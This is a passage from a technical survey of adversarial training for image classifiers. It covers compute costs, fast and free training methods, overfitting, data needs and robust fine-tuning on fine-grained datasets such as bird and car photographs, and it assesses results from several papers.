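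| Patch side (pixels) | Patches at 32 pixels | Patches at 224 pixels | Attention's share of the cost at 224 | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 196 | 4% | 51-fold |
| 4 | 64 | 3,136 | 40% | 81-fold |

With the usual 16-pixel patches, attention is still a small part of the transformer's compute at 224 pixels, and the total scales much like a convolutional network's. Using smaller patches to pick out details such as the windows of an aeroplane would take considerably more compute.

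### A training run on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the public code for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against two-step PGD at 4/255, using four P100 cards. The table lists the number of passes in each run.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
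| Training images | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Epochs (passes through the dataset) | 205 | 92 |
| Passes per image and epoch | 8 | 3 |
| Total passes | 82 million | about 353 million |
| Running time | 83 hours | 174 hours |
| Running time × number of cards | 83 hours | 696 hours |
| Card time per pass | 3.6 ms | 7.1 ms |

(The 92 epochs are the figure Wong and colleagues give for a companion run, and the two-step run presumably used the same number.)

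A pass on ImageNet took only about twice as long as one on CIFAR-10. This is mainly because the CIFAR-10 network was so wide that it needed a lot of computation per pixel, though the graphics cards also differed. Even with a two-step attack, ImageNet training took a long time, mostly because the dataset has 26 times as many images. A ten-step attack would have raised the running time from about seven days to about 27. Shafahi and colleagues mention two earlier ImageNet projects that used 53 and 128 graphics cards.

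Adversarial training takes far less computation on CUB, which has only 5,994 training images. Ten-step PGD training of a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs would take 6.6 million passes. At 7.1 ms per pass, that is about 13 hours on one P100, a card from 2016. Computation is therefore a serious obstacle to robust training on ImageNet but not on CUB. Anyone can avoid the larger computation by starting from a published robust ImageNet network.

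### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that ordinary training almost computes the attack already. The backward pass works from the output back to the first layer, and continuing it by one more layer gives the gradient for the pixels. Their "free" adversarial training uses this gradient as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
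2. Update the weights, and at the same time move the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within the budget.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch.
4. Start the next batch from the last perturbation.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" trains on each minibatch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, this method took 785 minutes to train and reached 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 5,418 minutes and 45.5% for seven-step PGD training. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than seven-step PGD training on both clean and attacked images.

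Free adversarial training did worse on ImageNet. The free ResNet-50 took 50 hours to train and reached 31.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the ResNet-50 trained with two-step PGD took 174 hours and reached 36.3%. The free model's clean accuracy was also four points lower. Shafahi and colleagues call the PGD results only slightly better and point out that a free ResNet-152 nearly closes the gap. But that network takes 2.4 times as long to train as the free ResNet-50, which reduces the time saved over PGD from 71% to about 31%.

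Repeating each batch may also hurt accuracy more when there are many classes. The network sees the same few images several times in a row and can lose accuracy on the rest. Shafahi and colleagues found that large values of m, the number of times each batch is repeated, hurt clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 2/255, raising m from 2 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 71.2% to 58.1%.

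### One step and growing images

Wong and colleagues trained with the single-step attack FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as a training method. They started from a random point within the budget and took one step of 1.25ε, so each update needed two passes. They also used two general speedups, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. With this combination, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in six minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti.

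That is nearly 800 times faster than the 83 hours above, but little of the speedup comes from the single-step attack. With the same general training techniques and the same smaller network, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17 minutes, so switching to the single-step attack made training only 2.8 times faster. The rest of the speedup came from those techniques and the smaller network. PGD also gained more from longer training, reaching 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best single-step network reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

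For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also trained on small images first. On four RTX 2080 Ti cards, the first six epochs took about 20 minutes each, the next six took 53 minutes each at a larger size, and the last three took 96 minutes each at full size. The whole run took 12 hours, compared with the 24 hours it would have taken if all fifteen epochs had used full-size images.

The resulting network had about the same robust accuracy as the free method, with 43.4% against 43.3% at 2/255 and 30.2% against 31.1% at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower at 2/255 and five points lower at 4/255. When classes are similar, this loss of accuracy may matter more than the hours of training saved.

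*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) applied the idea of starting at low resolution to much larger models. A convolutional pass at 112 pixels takes a quarter as much computation as one at 224, so doing 90% of the passes at 112 and the rest at 224 would cut the total by about two thirds. The paper's models are still in use, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several of them with other robust image encoders.

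The approach should suit a dataset of frogs and trucks better than one of aircraft variants. The network can learn the general shape of an aeroplane robustly from small images, but it has only the short final phase to learn details that distinguish the variants, such as the number of windows.

### When single-step training collapses

During single-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within a few epochs, and often within one, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and their CIFAR-10 results show that a small change in the training setup can trigger it.

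| Training attack at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The two collapsed networks have about the same clean accuracy as the others, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues instead detect it by periodically running PGD on a few training images. Stopping training at that point preserves some robustness, but in both failed runs it left clean accuracy at about 71%.

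*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such a case to the attack's fixed step size. Because the attack always moves the same distance, the network can reduce its training loss by bending the decision boundary so that it classifies correctly at the start and end of the step, leaving a region of wrong answers between them. When they tested a collapsed network with single steps of other sizes, accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. PGD finds the region of wrong answers because it takes smaller steps.

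A random start varies the end point, which helps, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that it doesn't prevent collapse at larger budgets. The paper instead attributes its success at small budgets to the total change being shorter on average. This helps because the single-step attack uses a linear approximation to the loss, which is more accurate over short distances.

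Later methods penalise curvature in the loss surface directly or adapt the step size. Teymourian and colleagues adapt the step size using a warning signal that compares the direction of the pixel gradient at the starting point with its direction at the attacked image. The signal takes little extra computation because training already produces both gradients. In one CIFAR-10 run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under the single-step attack. Teymourian and colleagues report that adjusting the step size with this signal consistently prevented the collapse.

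Wong and colleagues' ImageNet networks did not collapse at 4/255, so large image size alone does not cause collapse at that budget, even though an ℓ∞ step of a given size is seven times as long in ℓ2 at 224 pixels as at 32.

Nakka and Salzmann trained their bird classifiers with Wong and colleagues' recipe, using a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255. One classifier, attentional pooling on VGG-19, ended with 0.0% accuracy both on clean photographs and under every attack, and they say it did not converge. The clean result doesn't fit catastrophic overfitting, which leaves clean accuracy intact. Random guessing among 200 species would average 0.5%, so the network may have produced invalid numbers rather than just bad guesses.

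The cause is not established. The same method successfully trained VGG-16 and ResNet-34, and VGG-19 reached 68.2% clean accuracy when Nakka and Salzmann combined adversarial training with their own defence. So neither the bird photographs nor the architecture alone made training impossible, and a different learning rate or random seed might have fixed the problem.

### Attacking only some of the images

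A further way to save computation is to attack only a share p of the training images and train normally on the rest. The cost relative to full K-step training is then

$$\frac{1+pK}{1+K}.$$

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, found that attacking only half the training images recovers nearly all of the robustness of full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, even though the network never sees attacked versions of the other half. With a seven-step attack, this takes about 56% of the compute of full adversarial training.

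Robustness spread to classes that were never attacked during training. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cat images in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the other nine classes reached 37.8%, compared with almost zero when they attacked none. Attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Classes that are hard to classify help the others most, and they don't have to resemble the classes that benefit. Attacking cats made trucks more robust (53%) than attacking cars did (35%).

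The ImageNet subset leaves out classes that are similar to each other, such as breeds of dog. The experiment therefore did not test whether choosing the hardest classes would work for sparrows, even though most sparrow species are hard to classify. If telling two sparrow species apart under attack depends on a small marking that no other species has, training with attacks on other species may not teach the network to recognize that marking reliably. Choosing the hardest classes also helped less on the datasets with more classes, where a random choice did about as well.

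Several newer methods choose which images to attack during training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cut training time on CIFAR-100 from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes by attacking only 20% of the images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, training time fell from 230 to 114 minutes. Ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet took 65 minutes, so attacking every image added 165 minutes. A fifth of that would have brought the total to about 98 minutes, and choosing the images presumably took the other 16.

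Papers sometimes overstate the savings. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) claims a reduction of nearly a factor of two on CIFAR-10, but its reported times fall from 256 minutes to 199, a factor of 1.29. It also says that computation falls in proportion to the share of images attacked, which leaves out the pass that every image needs for the weight update.

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) skip the attack in the first epochs instead of for some images. They train adversarially for the remaining epochs and report savings of 8% to 25% with equal or better robustness. These savings are consistent with the pass count, since with a ten-step attack, training normally for the first fifth of the epochs cuts the number of passes by 18%.

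*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents a method that avoids computing the attack's gradients and needs less computation than PGD with three or more steps. The paper tests it only on MNIST and makes no claims about larger images.

On full-size ImageNet, researchers commonly reduce computation in a simpler way, by using fewer attack steps. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three steps instead of ten, which cuts the number of passes per image from eleven to four, but still attributes the scarcity of large-scale results to the computation required. Singh and colleagues used two steps and started from ordinary ImageNet weights, but trained for up to 300 epochs. At three passes per image, that is up to about 1.2 billion passes, more than three times as many as in the ImageNet run above. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for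 its robust networks.

### Why robust training needs more images

A simple model shows why a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. A learner flips the sign of the training images from the second class, averages all N training images, and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier.

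Each weight is then 0.1 plus a random error of about 1/√N. On a clean image, these errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up its 3,072 terms. But an attacker who may shift every value by 0.05 moves each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

$$0.05\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Here the errors cannot cancel, because only their sizes count. The classifier has to learn each weight fairly accurately before it can withstand the attack. Working out the two accuracies gives:

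| Training images N | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 29% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 67% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Ten images are enough for 95% accuracy on clean images, but the same robust accuracy takes about a hundred.

Larger images can raise or lower robust accuracy. With 150,528 values, the number in a 224×224 image, robust accuracy in the model drops below 0.1% for ten training images but rises above 99% for thirty. The extra values increase both the useful signal and the attacker's advantage, and they widen the gap between the two. The signal becomes the larger of the two at about 20 training images. These numbers don't carry over to photographs, where neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information and the classes differ in more complicated ways.

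Real networks show this gap. The robust accuracy of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less than half as high on test images as on training images, even with 5,000 training images per class. More data narrows the gap. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) summarise work in which large numbers of synthetic images improved adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose with more data and larger models but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

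The usual ways to get more training images from CUB's few photographs per species have limited benefit. The rotated and flipped copies Nakka and Salzmann used added no new birds. Attacked images don't either, since each lies within ε of an existing photograph. Generated images could add new poses and backgrounds, but if the generator got a species' markings wrong, such as a sparrow's stripe, the network would learn the wrong distinction.

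Having 30 images per class instead of 5,000 is a less severe shortage than it seems, because the species share most of their features. A network can use all 5,994 photographs to learn what a wing looks like and how to recognise one under attack, and pretraining on ImageNet provides more images to learn from. The network depends on a species' own 30 images only to learn the markings that set that species apart.

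### Robust overfitting

Training with multi-step attacks can also cause a slower form of overfitting, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on new images it peaks and then declines. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting does not require a weak training attack.

Losch and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to keep the version of the network that was most robust on held-out images. Robustness typically peaks soon after a reduction in the learning rate. They run AutoAttack on 10% of the validation images after each reduction, choose the most robust version, and report its results on the other 90%.

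A small dataset makes robust overfitting more likely, because the network can memorise it sooner, and also makes it harder to spare images for the validation set needed to detect it. CUB's standard split has no validation set. Holding back a tenth of its training images would leave 27 photographs per species instead of 30. With the 600 or so held-back images, an estimate of robust accuracy near 17% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a large decline but not to find the exact peak.

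Nakka and Salzmann trained for a fixed number of epochs and reduced the learning rate every ten epochs. Robust accuracy on birds could therefore be low partly because training continued after it had peaked. Plotting robust accuracy on both training and test images throughout training would show how much this contributed.

### Accuracy lost on unaltered images

Finally, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The table compares networks with the same architecture, trained with and without attacks. The ImageNet and CIFAR figures come from Shafahi and colleagues, and the bird and car figures are for Nakka and Salzmann's attentional pooling network with VGG-16.

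| Dataset | Training attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 steps, 8/255 | 95.0% | 87.3% | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 steps, 8/255 | 78.8% | 59.9% | 19.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 steps, 4/255 | 76.0% | 64.1% | 11.9 |
| Birds (CUB) | 1 step, 8/255 | 78.0% | 54.9% | 23.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 1 step, 8/255 | 91.2% | 86.2% | 5.0 |

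Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy most for birds and least for cars, where the loss is smaller even than on CIFAR-10. A fine-grained dataset with large images therefore doesn't necessarily lose much clean accuracy. Neither image size nor the number of classes explains why the loss is more than four times as large for birds as for cars, just as neither explains the gap in robust accuracy between these two networks.

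The loss also more than doubles from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, although the image size is the same. The number of classes, the number of images per class and class similarity all change, so any of them could be responsible.

Class similarity is a plausible cause of the lost clean accuracy. To resist an attack, a network has to ignore cues that a small perturbation can erase, and those may be almost the only cues that distinguish similar classes. Wang, Eykholt and colleagues gained clean accuracy by requiring less robustness between similar classes, but this is only weak evidence, since a smaller perturbation budget raises clean accuracy whether or not the classes are similar.

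None of these comparisons isolates the effect of class similarity. Comparing Imagenette's dissimilar classes with Imagewoof's dog breeds could do so, if clean accuracy is measured before and after adversarial training. If similarity causes the loss, clean accuracy should fall more on Imagewoof.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Losch and colleagues found that attacking fewer than half of the training images gave higher clean accuracy than attacking all of them, but lower robustness. *Generalist++*, which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised the clean accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points. Both gains are small compared with the 23 points lost on birds.

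## Fine-tuning robust pretrained models on fine-grained datasets

Hardly anyone trains a bird classifier from random weights when there are only 30 photographs per species. The usual approach is to take a network already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each species, and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on the bird photographs. Fine-tuning can update all the weights, only the new last layer (linear probing), or a small selection of weights.

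Ordinary fine-tuning uses clean photographs, so the training loss does not penalize the network for losing any robustness it learned on ImageNet. Robust fine-tuning is adversarial training that starts from pretrained weights, so the network learns from attacked photographs. Nakka and Salzmann trained their bird and car classifiers this way, starting from an ordinary ImageNet network, but one can also start from a robust one.

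### Robust pretraining and clean accuracy

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tests whether robust ImageNet networks reach higher clean accuracy on other datasets. It does not attack the networks after transfer, so it does not measure whether they stay robust.

They trained each architecture once on clean ImageNet images and nine more times against ℓ2 attacks, with ε between 0.01 and 5. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, an ε of 1 changes each color value by about 0.66 on the 0–255 scale, and an ε of 5 by about 3.3. They then froze the features and trained a new last layer on each of 12 datasets. The table shows clean accuracy for ResNet-50 on eight of them, with the best ε in brackets. For the last two columns, they shrank every image to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged it again.

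| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining | Best robust pretraining | Shrunk, ordinary | Shrunk, best robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 94.8% (3) | 79.6% | 94.8% (3) |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 79.4% (3) | 58.0% | 79.5% (3) |
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | 82.2% | 82.5% (0.05) | 42.7% | 59.8% (3) |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.7% | 54.8% (0.01) | 23.6% | 33.9% (3) |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 37.3% | 41.8% (1) | 15.9% | 28.6% (3) |
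| Stanford Cars | 44.5% | 47.3% (0.5) | 13.2% | 24.2% (3) |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 48.4% | 49.2% (0.1) | 13.9% | 23.1% (1) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 90.9% | 91.3% (0.03) | 54.0% | 70.2% (1) |

At the original image sizes, robust pretraining improves accuracy greatly on the two CIFAR datasets, by a few points on aircraft and cars, and hardly at all on the rest. Choosing the wrong ε can reduce accuracy considerably. The best value for CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy on Birdsnap to 37.1%, 11 points below ordinary pretraining.

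Whether the pretrained network is robust matters much less when all its weights are fine-tuned. Salman and colleagues compared the best robust and best ordinary networks across architectures and report accuracies of 86.3% against 86.2% on aircraft, 76.4% against 75.9% on Birdsnap, and 91.4% for both on cars. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset where robust pretraining gained as much as three points.

Some of the larger gains with frozen features may also have little to do with robustness. Pretraining with ε = 0.01 raised the widest network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.7% to 72.9%, but ResNet-50's only from 57.9% to 60.1%. An attack of that size changes each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level, so it should hardly affect training. Something else probably differed between the ordinary and robust versions of the widest network.

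### Do finer features need a smaller ε?

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε is smaller for datasets that require finer features. They illustrate this with two classes that differ only by δ in one pixel. If δ is less than ε, a network trained to ignore every change up to ε will also ignore that pixel, so its features can't separate the classes.

The results at the original image sizes don't fit this well. Aircraft variants and car models need fine distinctions, yet ResNet-50 did best on them with ε values of 1 and 0.5. On the coarser Caltech-256 and SUN397, it did best with 0.05 and 0.01. The best ε is also a noisy measure. For aircraft, it is 1 with ResNet-50 but 0.05 with the widest network, and accuracy can differ by nearly two points between neighbouring values of ε for no obvious reason.

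Salman and colleagues had no measure of how fine the necessary features are, so they used resolution as a rough substitute. Enlarging a CIFAR image turns each pixel into many, which increases the ℓ2 distance between classes. To make resolution comparable across all 12 datasets, they shrank every image to 32 pixels and enlarged it again. With frozen ResNet-50 features, the best ε was then between 1 and 5 for every dataset, similar to the results for CIFAR. They considered this supporting but not conclusive evidence for their hypothesis.

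The test shows that the best ε depends heavily on how much detail the images contain. For cars, it rose from 0.5 to 3 even though the classes, the number of photographs and the network's input size stayed the same.

However, the distance between classes can't explain the rise. Replacing each block of pixels with its average never increases the ℓ2 distance between two images, by the same inequality that gave the shrink-first baseline. (Salman and colleagues interpolated instead of copying averages across blocks, which should make little difference.) Shrinking therefore brought the car models closer together, so under the hypothesis, the best ε should have fallen.

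A simpler explanation is that an ordinary ImageNet network relies on fine texture, which enlarged low-resolution images lack. Robust networks depend more on coarse shapes, which remain visible at low resolution. This would also explain why robust pretraining helps so much on CIFAR images, regardless of the number of classes.

The test does not settle the effect of class similarity, because shrinking the images changes the detail in all the datasets at once. If similar classes needed a much smaller ε, the fine-grained datasets should still peak at a smaller ε than the coarse ones when all have the same resolution. Birdsnap and the pet breeds do peak at ε = 1 instead of 3, but they score only 0.1 and 0.7 points higher there than at 3. Aircraft and cars peak at 3, like the coarse datasets.

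The pattern is also weaker when fine-tuning updates all the weights. The best ε for the downscaled datasets ranges from 0.1 for flowers to 5 for textures, and on Birdsnap the best robust pretrained model does only 0.3 points better than a standard one.

These fine-tuned networks also show how much clean accuracy the shrink-first baseline would lose on real photographs. Starting from ordinary weights, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 52.3% on Birdsnap, from 85.6% to 65.8% on aircraft and from 91.0% to 74.8% on cars. Caltech-256 isn't fine-grained, but accuracy on it also fell by 16 points, as much as on cars.

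### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tracked robustness throughout ordinary fine-tuning. They started from a vision transformer with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images) and attacked it repeatedly with 15-step PGD at 1/255. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy reached about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%. Stopping early would keep some robustness but reduce clean accuracy.

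They compared seven fine-tuning methods. BitFit updates only the bias terms, the constants added in each layer. Adapter and Compacter leave the original weights unchanged and insert small trainable modules, which have fewer parameters in Compacter. LoRA adds a low-rank correction to the attention weights, and IA3 rescales the signals inside each layer. The other two methods are linear probing and full fine-tuning.

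For each method, Li and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy at many stages of training and discarded any point if another was higher on both. The area under the curve through the remaining points measures how well the method balances the two.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
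| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

They conclude that BitFit suits simple datasets and Compacter suits complex ones. But Compacter beats BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three datasets where it wins, while BitFit has more than twice Compacter's area on CIFAR-10, so BitFit would be the better single choice for all five datasets. They also report in the abstract that Compacter beats the average method by 57.5% on Caltech-256, but in their table that is its lead on Stanford Dogs, and its lead on Caltech-256 is 24%.

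The split doesn't follow class similarity either. Caltech-256 has 256 mostly dissimilar classes, yet the methods rank in much the same order on it as on birds. BitFit is clearly best only on the two CIFAR datasets, which are the only ones with 32-pixel images. They also gained most from robust pretraining in Salman and colleagues' experiments. But they have at least 500 training images per class, many more than the other three datasets, so resolution isn't the only possible cause.

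Li and colleagues attribute the steeper loss of robustness on birds and dogs to smaller differences between classes, which force the network to use fragile details. But at this small budget, three of the seven methods have a larger area, and so a better compromise, on CUB's 200 bird species than on CIFAR-10's ten easily distinguished classes.

They also offer a mathematical argument that updating more weights makes a network rely on weaker cues. An image has d weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean of η or −η depending on the class. The pretrained classifier gives every feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. For 99% accuracy, they require

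$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

which falls as k grows. This treats the original and added contributions as independent, although they come from the same features. Including the overlap gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33\,\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k},$$

which is 2.33/√d both when k = 0 and when k = d. That makes sense, because updating every weight in this model merely doubles them all and can't change a label. The argument therefore doesn't explain why full fine-tuning did poorly in the experiments.

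None of this is evidence of robustness at the usual budgets. An ℓ∞ attack at 1/255 uses a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. In earlier tests, models given ordinary fine-tuning on Stanford Cars had almost no accuracy left under the stronger attacks.

### Freezing robust features

Ordinary fine-tuning can preserve robustness if the network was already robust and its features stay frozen. In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on 100 CUB species. They then froze its features and trained it to classify new species from one or five clean photographs of each.

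Their classifier represents each species by a point in feature space and picks the species whose point lies in the most similar direction to the image's features. With a single photograph that point could be far from typical, so they average the photograph's features z with the centres μᵢ of the m most similar training species:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m+1}\left(z+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i\right).$$

The method uses m = 2 and, with five photographs, averages the five resulting points. On CUB, its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 44.3%, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary linear layer on the same features.

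Every test used five randomly drawn new classes, so the number of classes and the number of photographs per new class were the same for each dataset. With five photographs per class, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.5% | 44.3% | 38% |
| TieredImageNet | 68.5% | 44.6% | 35% |
| CIFAR-FS (from CIFAR-100) | 64.4% | 39.1% | 39% |
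| Mini-ImageNet | 61.3% | 33.4% | 45% |

(The attack success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.)

The network did about as well on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, as on the other datasets, even though it had learned from only about 5,900 bird photographs, compared with 38,400 images for Mini-ImageNet. Subramanya and Pirsiavash note that the new classes resemble the training classes more in CUB than in the other datasets. Similarity between classes can therefore help, because features that withstand attacks on some birds are useful for recognising others.

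The test is easier than normal bird classification, though, because five species drawn at random from 50 will seldom include two near-identical sparrows. A classifier for all 200 species always has to separate such pairs.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash found that freezing the features gave the best results in all their experiments. They suggest that training further on clean images could make the network lose its robustness. Training the last layer on attacked versions of the few new photographs didn't help either. On Mini-ImageNet with one photograph per class, robust accuracy was 19.6% without attacks during training and about 19% with them.

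### Attacking during fine-tuning

For a dataset with thousands of photographs, one can fine-tune the whole network adversarially. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest comparison of ways to do this. It combines 40 pretrained networks with two training losses and three fine-tuning schedules on six datasets, for 1,440 fine-tuned networks. Four of the datasets are fine-grained (aircraft, cars, flowers and pet breeds). The other two are Caltech-101, which has 101 varied object classes, and UC Merced Land Use, which has aerial photographs.

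All images were resized to 224×224, and training used a ten-step attack at 4/255 in ℓ∞. The standard loss is cross-entropy on attacked images. The alternative is TRADES:

$$L = \text{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image x, and KL measures how much the output probabilities for the attacked image x′ differ from those for x. The study set β to 1.

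The study tested each network on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, and against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1. It seems to have applied only one of AutoAttack's four attacks to each test image, rotating through them. If so, the robust accuracies are too high, although comparisons between networks may still hold.

The best network was a ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with about 90 million parameters. It had ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, then 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the five tests and six datasets. The best network with 50 epochs of linear probing averaged 30%, and the best with five epochs of full fine-tuning averaged 26%.

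With the long schedule, the best robustly pretrained network ranked ninth. But the robust networks were pretrained only on the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes, so comparing them with ImageNet-22k networks mixes the effect of the pretraining method with that of the pretraining data. The next table includes only networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet. It gives average accuracy over all tests and datasets, calculated from the published totals, with the better of the two losses.

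| Network | 50 epochs, ordinary pretraining | 50 epochs, robust pretraining | 5 epochs, ordinary pretraining | 5 epochs, robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 22.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.0% | 49.0% | 18.4% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.7% | 55.4% | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 28.0% | 44.0% | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 41.7% | 30.9% | 13.9% | 9.5% |

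With 50 epochs, robust pretraining helped ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small a lot, hurt ViT-Base, and made little difference to the ConvNeXts. The original training recipes also differed, which may explain some of these gaps.

In the five-epoch ranking in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the top four places went to robustly pretrained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, each with both losses. For the other three networks in the table, ordinary pretraining gave a higher average. The paper still calls robust pretraining the clear winner when compute is limited.

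Training for five epochs also gave the networks very few weight updates. The batch size was 1,042 and the flower dataset has 1,020 training images, so each network received one update per epoch, or five in total. On the aircraft dataset, each received at most 20. The results therefore show which networks adapt within a few updates, and a smaller batch size might well have changed the ranking.

Pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of the smaller standard ImageNet raised ConvNeXt-Base's average from 54.7% to 66.0%, much more than robust pretraining did. ConvNeXt-Tiny's average fell from 52.0% to 50.2% with the same change.

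TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, especially for large convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-Base, the best model, averaged 66% with TRADES and 53% with standard adversarial training. For networks built only from attention layers, the two losses did about equally well.

The study also recommends changing the loss between robust pretraining and fine-tuning, because the best robustly pretrained network on five of the six datasets was trained this way. But all the robust networks were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES. These networks may have done better simply because TRADES is the better loss.

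In 2023, Liu, Xu and colleagues proposed TWINS, a method for fine-tuning robust networks pretrained on ImageNet, to address the same problem. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* groups TWINS with earlier work that supports robust pretraining when fine-tuning updates few weights, but notes that each of these studies covered only one type and size of architecture.

### Coarse and fine-grained datasets

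Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets, so results on a coarse dataset would have led to the right choice of network type for a fine-grained one. But the best networks exceeded 80% accuracy on all five tests only for Caltech-101 and Land Use, the two coarse datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Above 80% on all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced Land Use | 21 | 68 | yes |
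| Caltech-101 | 101 | 58 | yes |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 85 | no |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 35 | no |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 33 | no |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 10 | no |

Cars, aircraft and flowers all have fewer training images per class than the coarse datasets, which could explain their lower accuracy. The pet dataset is more informative because it has more images per class than either coarse dataset and fewer classes than Caltech-101. ImageNet contains many dogs, and the input size was the same. Class similarity is therefore a plausible reason for the lower accuracy on pets, though animals also vary more in pose than aerial photographs do. The 80% threshold doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is.

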